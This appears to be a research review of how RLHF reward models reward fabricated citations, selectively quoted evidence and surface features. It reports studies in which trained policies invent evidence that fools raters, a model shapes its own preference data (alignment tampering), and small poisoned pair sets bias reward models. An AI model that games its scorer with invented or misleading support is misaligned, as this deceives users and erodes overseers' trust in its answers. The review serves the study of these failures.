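# How reward models score fabricated, manipulated and self-generated evidence

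## What a reward model sees and how its score steers training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same question, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people picked. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

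Answers often include support, such as a reference, a proof, or a line reporting that all the tests passed. A person with enough time could check this support, but a reward model usually can't, because it receives only the question and the answer. If the support is false but looks right, it can still raise the score, and training then makes false support more common.

### From comparisons to a score

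*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which many later projects build on. About 40 contractors wrote answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. For the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer that picks words, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

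In the last step, the language model, usually called the policy during training, answered prompts from a set of 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person labelled anything at this stage.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects comparisons to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

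P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 points to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons.

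That loss has no term for truth. Each label records which answer a person picked, but not why. If a citation influenced the choice, the reward model learns to score such citations higher, and whether the cited paper exists affects the label only if the person checked.

Reward models also fit human preferences only loosely. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on, and 70% accurate for other contractors. Much of the remaining error presumably comes from disagreement between people, which no scorer could predict.

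Suppose a user asks a medical question and the policy can give one of two nearly identical answers. With made-up numbers, the plain answer scores 1.2, and the other, which adds a reference to a journal article that does not exist, scores 2.0. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts a fairly mild preference for the fake citation, with people choosing that answer 69% of the time.

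### How a small lead becomes a habit

Training does not leave it mild. The standard objective asks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and π₀ is the policy as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has drifted. It is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It equals zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy puts weight on answers it used to give rarely. β sets the price of drifting.

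This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) put to use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call this policy π* and substitute it into the objective, the objective for each prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

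Z cancels when two answers are compared, so full optimisation multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(lead / β). The fake citation's lead was 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% preference under the reward model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the starting policy chose the version with the fake citation once in 100 tries and the plain version otherwise. At β = 0.5, the odds of choosing the fake would be multiplied by exp(1.6), or about 5, and the policy would end up choosing it about once in 21 tries. At β = 0.1, they would be multiplied by exp(8), or about 3,000, and the policy would end up choosing it about 97 times in 100.

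Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the formula is still a good guide to the direction of change, and it shows two limits of the KL penalty. First, only the ratio r/β matters, so the same β restrains training less when the reward model's scores are more spread out. Second, the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, not from the truth. A starting policy that already invents references half the time needs to drift only a little to invent them most of the time. At β = 0.5, the same lead raises its rate from 50% to 83%.

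### What each kind of scorer receives

People now use "reward model" loosely for anything that supplies the training score. For questions about false evidence, it is most useful to sort these scorers by their input.

| Scorer | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | The prompt and the answer | One number |
| Judge without a reference answer | Grading instructions, the prompt, and one or more answers | A grade or verdict, often with reasons |
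| Judge with a reference answer | The same, plus an answer already known to be right | A grade or verdict |
| Verifier | The answer, plus something outside it, such as a database, a reference answer or a test run | Usually pass or fail |

A judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers in words. Judges are easy to set up, and many developers now use them in place of trained reward models, but results for one kind of scorer may not apply to the other. Lambert notes that judges have tended to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

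A reference answer helps a reward model check only the claims it covers. The model can use it to catch a wrong result in an arithmetic problem, but not to check whether an article cited in a footnote exists. Verifiers also miss errors in the parts of a response they don't check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a checker that looks only at the final answer will pass a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

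The scalar reward model and the judge without a reference answer are the least able to detect an invented citation, since neither gets any outside information. Suppose two answers are identical except that one cites a real article and the other an invented one, both with believable authors, a believable journal and a believable year. The input doesn't show whether either article exists, so the scores can differ only if the scorer's weights respond to some difference between the two strings. Sometimes they do. Reward models begin as language models trained on a great deal of text, so their weights may respond to a famous paper's citation or to the telltale form of a clumsy fake. Without such cues, the scorer has to give both answers the same score.

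That shared score will roughly reflect how such references fared on average in the comparisons. If nine in ten were genuine and people liked them, every genuine-looking reference gets nearly full marks, including the fake one in ten. This is reasonable on the original data, where most such references are genuine. But the policy can change that proportion, because inventing a reference is much easier than finding a real one that fits. As training makes references more frequent, the genuine share can fall while the reward model, whose weights no longer change, keeps giving them the same high score.

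Wang and colleagues call the general problem compression. A score reduces the many dimensions of human aims to one, so very different answers can get the same score. In their example, a flawed scorer gives the same score to a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument.

There is some evidence that training with a reward model works better against fabrication when the prompt contains the facts. Ouyang and colleagues tested "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising, where the answer should add nothing to the source text in the prompt. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Both the human raters and the reward model could check the answers against the source. However, the baseline was GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so some unknown part of the improvement came from fine-tuning on written demonstrations.

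A reward model may not use the facts in its input. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired similar questions that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for, and tested whether a reward model scored the right answer above the other question's answer. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B did so 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 83% for people. Those models were small by today's standards, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. The test still helps distinguish a reward model that lacks the relevant fact from one that has it and ignores it. A better reward model can fix the second problem.

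### Overoptimisation, and what has changed since 2022

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the quality it stands for, or while making that quality worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the policy sometimes produces fake citations and they score well, training makes it produce them more often, whether or not it intends anything by them.

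The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human grading would have cost too much at the scale needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The team used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

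They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as coefficients fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

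Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than they were at the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), though its formula can't hold very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

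Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gains eroded more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, since at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

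Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy moving outside the region where the reward model was trained. In their example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The same can happen with citations. Random error alone would not cause the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scorers still raises true quality on average, although part of the gain in proxy score is luck. One remedy is to gather new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model. By their formula, splitting the same distance into k such rounds adds b · d · log k to the gold score, if the coefficients stay constant. With citations, this would work only if the people making the new comparisons caught the fakes.

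Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem there in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data, according to a later review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

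The rise and fall is only one possible shape. Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for methods that select among finished answers, true quality can also climb steadily, drop from the start, or drop and then recover. Lambert's claim that overoptimisation is unavoidable in RLHF looks too strong as a description of the curve itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why a wrong score need not do harm: if every answer gets the same undeserved bonus, the ranking doesn't change. Errors matter when they favour something that optimisation can find. A bonus for fake citations is harmful because only some answers get it and the policy can add fake citations at will.

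A third change concerns deliberate manipulation. In 2022, Gao and colleagues excluded it because their models were too weak for it, and they cautioned that their scaling laws might not hold once models became capable enough. That reason no longer applies, and the survey by Wang and colleagues has categories for policies that exploit a judge's biases or rewrite the tests meant to check them.

The newest work brings in the amount of data, which the 2022 formulas left vague. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true quality can't exceed

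σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the budget and the logarithm sets the limit. Letting the model drift further than the comparisons can support brings no guaranteed gain and risks overoptimisation, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

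In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The best attainable gold score closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. This growth is slow, since going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The team tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

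Both sets of curves depend on the gold model, which is itself a reward model and reads the same prompt and answer as the proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want. An invented reference that raised the gold model's score would count as a real improvement in these experiments.

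## Fabricated evidence in the human comparisons that train reward models

A label records which answer won a comparison but not why, so false evidence can get credit either because the rater believed it or because the answer containing it was better in some other way.

Most discussion of raters being fooled goes back to one study, in which people judged answers from models before and after RLHF. Critics later found serious faults in the study's training code, which change how its results should be interpreted.

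### Wrong answers that raters accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers. The first was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of around 5,000 tokens. The team reduced each question's choices to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems. The policy wrote a Python program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 per problem on average).

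For QuALITY, the team trained against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on 8,525 human judgements of answers and their arguments, and the other on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. APPS had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the team used a simple verifier as a stand-in for human checking. A program scored 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 if not. In a pilot, people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and the verifier's scores correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's judgements and another's.

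The team trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, then hired 35 people to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 programming students to judge the APPS programs. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each QuALITY answer and ten for each program. They could consult the passage or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgements. However, most people would need about 15 minutes, not three, to read 5,000 tokens.

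| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

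Approval is the share of outputs that raters called correct. Actual correctness hardly improved, and in the Chatbot Arena run it fell by 1.8 points. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, calculated on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. Wen and colleagues write that this rate rose by 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, but these figures are percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, the rises are about 59% and 62%.

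Careless rating doesn't seem to explain this. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on those from before training (558 seconds against 540), and 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained policy. When the team trained policies directly on whether the answer was right, correctness rose and the false positive rate went up much less. So the flawed score, rather than reinforcement learning in general, probably caused the problem.

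Wen and colleagues then read the QuALITY arguments to see what had convinced people. The policy invented evidence both before and after training, but raters found it more convincing after training. Some of the earlier evidence was nonsense or had nothing to do with the answer. In one example, about funding for open-access journals, the earlier policy gave a plain argument with no figures. The trained policy gave what looked like quotations from economic studies, with researchers' names, years and dollar amounts, which Wen and colleagues class as fabricated. The rater agreed with the wrong answer and mentioned the statistics "in the article" as a reason.

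Other arguments quoted real fragments of the passage, picked to favour the wrong choice. These are harder to catch, because a rater who looks up the quotation will find it in the passage. The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier policy sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other.

All of this comes from reading examples. Wen and colleagues did not count how often evidence was false, so we can't tell whether fabrication became more common or how much of the 24-point rise came from it rather than from tidier arguments.

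### The faults in the training code

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to build on the study. When the team re-ran the Chatbot Arena setting with the original code, the training score rose and accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The team looked for the cause and found two major faults.

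First, the reward models did not receive the passage when they scored arguments about it during reinforcement learning, and the task-specific model had not received it when learning from human judgements either. Second, the code cut the policy's copy of the passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient.

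So the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

Readers of the original paper could hardly have known this. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received the beginning of the passage.

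Chandna and colleagues then corrected the Chatbot Arena setting. They gave both models the full passage, which was too long for Llama 2, so they used Llama 3.1 instead. They also had the policy argue before answering. Their new prompts described a checker that marks whether each quotation exactly matches the passage, and instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that failed. Accuracy rose with the training score, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

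A further run complicates the explanation. The team kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut the policy's copy as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising training score with falling accuracy, so they conclude that it had already disappeared. Under the broader definition, where a score rises without any gain in quality, a run that stays near chance could still count.

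The same run also conflicts with their summary, which attributes the original hacking entirely to the two faults. Reintroducing the faults did not reproduce the fall in accuracy, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. They did not test which, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors.

Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they built the flaws into the reward models on purpose, withholding the passage to simulate real raters, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that frontier labs may be able to afford long inputs but many other companies may not. They stand by the word "unintended", saying they never prompted or trained the policy to deceive,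 though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply is partly convincing, because people do often judge answers without reading the sources. Wen and colleagues justify the design by citing earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the full passage, but those judges had other help, including a tool that marked whether quotations were genuine. The reward models in this study had nothing comparable. It is also hard to see why a developer would withhold most of the passage from the policy, even if there is a reason to withhold it from the reward model.

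The critique most seriously weakens the claim that misleading answers emerge from "standard, innocuous practices". It also makes the QuALITY figures a poor guide to the size of the effect in a well-built system, and it weakens the finding that RLHF did not improve correctness on that task. The task-specific setting, which Chandna and colleagues did not correct, has the same faults, so its figures deserve the same caution.

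Other claims still hold, including the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular trained policies. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and nobody has shown that its ratings were wrong. The problems with the programming result are less serious. The code cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues did not re-run that training, and they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in production systems trained on users' feedback.

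*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence for that general point. RLHF raised the share of answers with the evaluator's top rating to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language on a benchmark about marketing products, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. Unverified claims are not always false, so this is weaker evidence that RLHF increases fabrication than that it makes models less careful with the truth in general.

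The original QuALITY runs left out the passage, which is a bug when the passage is in the prompt. For fabricated evidence, though, they are a fair model of what happens when an answer cites a journal article, because the reward model normally doesn't have the article and the policy often doesn't either. The corrected run is a fair model of summarising a document that both have in full.

Neither version tested what happens when fooled raters supply the next round of labels. People with no time limit made the judgements used to train the task-specific reward model, and the raters with three minutes took part only in the final evaluation. If those raters had also labelled the trained policy's answers for a new reward model, they would have marked around two-thirds of the wrong ones as right. The new comparisons could then have made overoptimisation worse.

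### False support that comes along with quality

A reward model can learn to value false support even if no rater believes it. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of two features,

r = w₁ · quality + w₂ · citation

where "citation" is 1 if the answer has one and 0 if not. Suppose also that in every comparison the winning answer is one unit better and has a citation, while the losing answer has none. The loss for each comparison is then

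−log sigmoid(w₁ + w₂)

This depends only on the sum of the weights, so giving all the credit to quality fits the data as well as giving it all to the citation. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so if they start at zero, ordinary gradient descent raises them equally. The citation then gets half the credit even if no rater looked at it. A real reward model is far more complicated, but its data can have the same ambiguity. To resolve it, developers need comparisons that separate the two features, such as a good answer without a citation beating a poor answer with one.

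The policy affects how many such comparisons there are, because it writes the answers that people compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that the model in training can influence the preference data so that RLHF strengthens an unwanted behaviour. The paper calls this "alignment tampering", though the model need not intend to tamper or be aware that it is in training.

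To create an extreme case, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give one of two kinds of answer, about equally often, when a certain common phrase appeared in the prompt. One kind was helpful and safe but repeatedly used the word "AI", while the other avoided the word but was poor and sometimes harmful. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt to train a scalar reward model.

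Only the winner contained the keyword in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without the keyword 79.4% of the time when the team gave it pairs with similar content. The team also had 20 people label 1,000 of the prompts, and the results were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

The reward model learned the opposite of GPT-4.1's preference. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. Answers with the keyword averaged 5.84, and those without it averaged 5.23. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.61 difference corresponds to a preference of about 65%. PPO used a KL penalty of β = 0.001, so at full optimisation the same difference would multiply the odds of using the keyword by exp(610). Training stopped well short of that optimum but still raised the share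 of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. The share also reached 100% with DPO, and best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%.

Hahm and colleagues varied the set-up to find out what the effect depends on. Best-of-16 still raised the share of answers with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were only slightly better than the rest. The share did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good. The effect did not require the special phrase in the prompt. Without it, the policy linked quality and keyword on all prompts, and best-of-16 raised the share from 45.4% to 97.2%.

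A clean reward model does not solve the problem either. The team tried four public reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. Selecting answers with these models still made the keyword more common, because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained it. In the reverse test, the team took policies with no built-in link between keyword and quality and trained them against reward models that had been trained on the biased comparisons. The keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% for another. Biased data alone therefore spread the keyword somewhat, but much less than when the policy also had the link.

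The usual defences either limited improvement in answer quality or failed to contain the keyword. Hahm and colleagues collected new comparisons over several rounds. The keyword soon appeared in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had it on both sides and did not train the reward model to favour it. By the fifth round it was spreading much more slowly, but answer quality was also improving more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but the resulting policies beat the starting policy only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the win rate exceeded 90%, but the keyword reached 100% of answers.

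The team also looked for answers that fall into two clusters with different scores, as a warning sign. This method identified prompts with the special phrase better than chance, but its 56% false positive rate would make it of little practical use.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training. They tested nine other biases, covering propaganda, brand promotion and goals such as self-preservation, and all nine grew under best-of-n selection. None of these biases was fabricated evidence, so extending the result to it is an inference.

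That step seems sound for how support looks, but not for whether it is false, because a reward model usually can't detect that. If careful answers tend to include references, the model can learn from the comparisons to reward references in general, including invented ones. Raters do seem to favor answers with more citations, as the next section discusses.

### How few comparisons it takes

A reward model can learn to favour a surface feature even when only some of the comparisons link it to quality. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took about 71,600 comparisons and removed the answers containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer marked as the winner. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 similar pairs. An unbiased model would favour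 the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Favoured bold text | Favoured lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each of these additions contains at most about 500 pairs. For lists, around 100 pairs were enough to produce most of the bias. The bias carried over into the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained against such reward models. It grew most when the policy kept producing new answers for the reward model to score, as in PPO, because adding a list is easier than improving the content.

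Hahm and colleagues needed more data for a similar effect. When they mixed pairs favouring the keyword into ordinary comparisons, the bias spread clearly once those pairs made up 5% of the total. They probably needed more because quality could also explain the choices in their pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' pairs, only formatting could explain the choice, so training attributed the preference entirely to formatting.

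Fake references could enter the data in either way. Two drafts that differ only in an invented source would resemble the formatting pairs, while a pair in which the better answer happens to cite an invented source would resemble the keyword pairs. But neither team tested references, and a general preference for plausible sources may be harder for a reward model to learn than a preference for bold text.

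A few hundred comparisons may not be enough for every attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who adds comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF. This is compatible with the results above, because biasing a score towards one easily recognised feature is a much smaller task than steering a whole policy to a chosen target. Such a bias may be enough to get false support rewarded.

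The reward model in the first row of the table still favoured bold text after Zhang and colleagues had removed every example of it from the data. In another experiment, deleting all pairs with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and made the reward model perform worse. A better method was to train a reward model with two outputs, one to capture the effect of formatting and the other to measure quality. This cut the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on standard tests.

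That method requires a program that can count the unwanted feature, which is easy for bold words and references. But a reward model that ignores the number of references doesn't reward genuine ones either, so this method can't replace looking up the references.

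## Fake citations and the reward for looking sourced

Counting the references in an answer is much faster than looking them up, so the people and programs that score answers may rely mostly on the count.

### How people vote on answers with citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people comparing the answers of two chatbots that could search the web. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimated each feature's weight. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209. Since sigmoid(0.209) is 0.55, an answer with a one-unit lead in citations on their normalised scale would win 55% of otherwise even contests.

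For about 800 conversations, the team also had a language model read the cited pages and decide whether each one supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had almost as much, at 0.273. These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have won for other reasons. The chatbots cited pages from real searches, so the result concerns irrelevant sources rather than invented ones, though a voter who doesn't open the link can't tell the two apart.

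Experts who could open the sources voted differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question, plus a smaller set of 169. When an answer's lead in citation count grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points in the larger set and 6.5 in the smaller one. More diverse citations raised the chance of winning by 1.8 points in the larger set and 11.7 in the smaller one.

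These votes conflict less with the Search Arena votes than they seem to. Hou and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of the citations, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Citing five sources once each gives an entropy of 2.3, and so does citing each twice. The penalty for citation count applies at a fixed level of diversity, so it mostly describes answers that cite the same works repeatedly. An answer that adds a new source, real or invented, usually increases its diversity along with its count.

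### Asking a model for sources

Chatbots have long invented references. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its academic references and GPT-4 made up 18%. Magesh and colleagues later found that commercial legal research tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search a database of cases before answering.

The usual explanation is that the model doesn't know a suitable work and produces something plausible instead. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which cites both findings, tests another explanation, that models learn to fabricate citations because training rewards answers for looking sourced. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before questioning any models.

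The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 concern invented works, so they have no correct citation. To check that the invented works did not exist, Naboulsi searched several databases and rejected any that closely resembled a real work in title or meaning.

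The answers came from three open models, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 and the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Their developers released checkpoints, or saved versions, from successive stages of training. Naboulsi used four checkpoints of each model: the base model (a raw text predictor), the version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the version after DPO, and the final release. Nine of the twelve checkpoints were post-trained.

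Each checkpoint answered every question four times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt contained only the question. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a note that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing, or a request for a long and detailed answer with no mention of sources. This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, and an answer with no citations counted as clean.

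Among the post-trained checkpoints, asking for citations raised the share of fabricated answers from 34% to 74%. These figures include a correction Naboulsi made after finding an error in the citation checks. Without the correction, the share rose from 32% to 57%. Among the base models, it fell from 9% to 0.8%. The difference between base and post-trained checkpoints appeared in all three subjects.

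The fourth prompt asked for a long answer, to test whether requests for citations increase fabrication only by making answers longer, with room for more references. It produced fabrication 45% of the time, 28 points below the request for citations (13 points without the correction). An earlier pilot on a single commercial model had suggested the opposite, so Naboulsi had written down in advance what result would count against the hypothesis.

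The control rules out length, but not the number of citations. If each citation had, hypothetically, an independent 50% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation would contain a fake half the time and an answer with two would contain one 75% of the time, even though the model was no more careless about each citation. Naboulsi found that much of the effect did come from the number of citations. In a later analysis with fifteen checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that ratio to 2.28.

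The three extra checkpoints in that analysis were Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-72B. With them included, fabrication among post-trained models still rose by about as much, from 35% to 75%. But the Qwen base model also fabricated more when asked for citations, from 48% to 72%, and Naboulsi does not know why. The fall in the other base models is therefore not a general rule.

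By contrast, the note about uncertainty reduced fabrication. Across all twelve checkpoints, the rate fell from 29% to 8% on questions about obscure works and from 55% to 14% on questions with no correct citation. Part of this drop came from citing less in general, since the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. Still, one added sentence prevented many of the fakes, so ignorance of the right reference can't be the whole explanation.

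### Whether the reward is responsible

Fabrication rose steeply during training. The table below averages Naboulsi's figures over the three original models and all four prompts. The last column is fabricated answers divided by answers with any citation.

| Stage of training | Answers with any citation | Fabricated answers | Fabricated, as a share of answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 7% | 48% |
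| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 33% | 54% |
| After DPO | 80% | 47% | 59% |
| Final release | 80% | 47% | 59% |

The main change is that the models learned to cite. About half of the base models' answers with citations already contained a fake one. The share in the last column rises only modestly, and it would have risen somewhat even if each citation were no more likely to be fake, because answers with citations went from an average of 1.3 citations to 1.7. The comparison is rough, because the base models and the later checkpoints did not cite on the same questions. But it suggests base models looked honest in this study mainly because they rarely cited anything.

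The timing of the rise counts against reward hacking as the explanation. Nearly two-thirds of the rise had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model. There was a further rise of 14 points after DPO, which trains on preferences, so preferences may have made the problem worse but can't have started it. The people or models who wrote the example answers may have learned that readers like references, but the study has no evidence on that.

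Naboulsi had also registered the more specific prediction that, if reward were driving fabrication, training should raise it most on questions about obscure works, where Naboulsi expected the incentive to fabricate to be greatest. A lack of knowledge alone should affect questions about obscure and nonexistent works similarly, because a model is unlikely to have memorized either.

The predicted effect did not appear. With twelve checkpoints, each stage of training raised the odds of fabrication 1.09 times as much for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), where a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. This was weak evidence either way, because Naboulsi had planned to use 23 checkpoints and the smaller study had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance rose to 83% and the ratio was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction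 from the prediction.

The null result may not count much against the reward-hacking explanation, because it is doubtful that the explanation implies the prediction. If a scorer never checks references, a fake one should not raise the score more on an obscure question than on an easy one. Training against that scorer should therefore encourage references on all questions, which is roughly what the table shows. The null result is stronger evidence against the idea that the policy fabricates references only when it can't find real ones.

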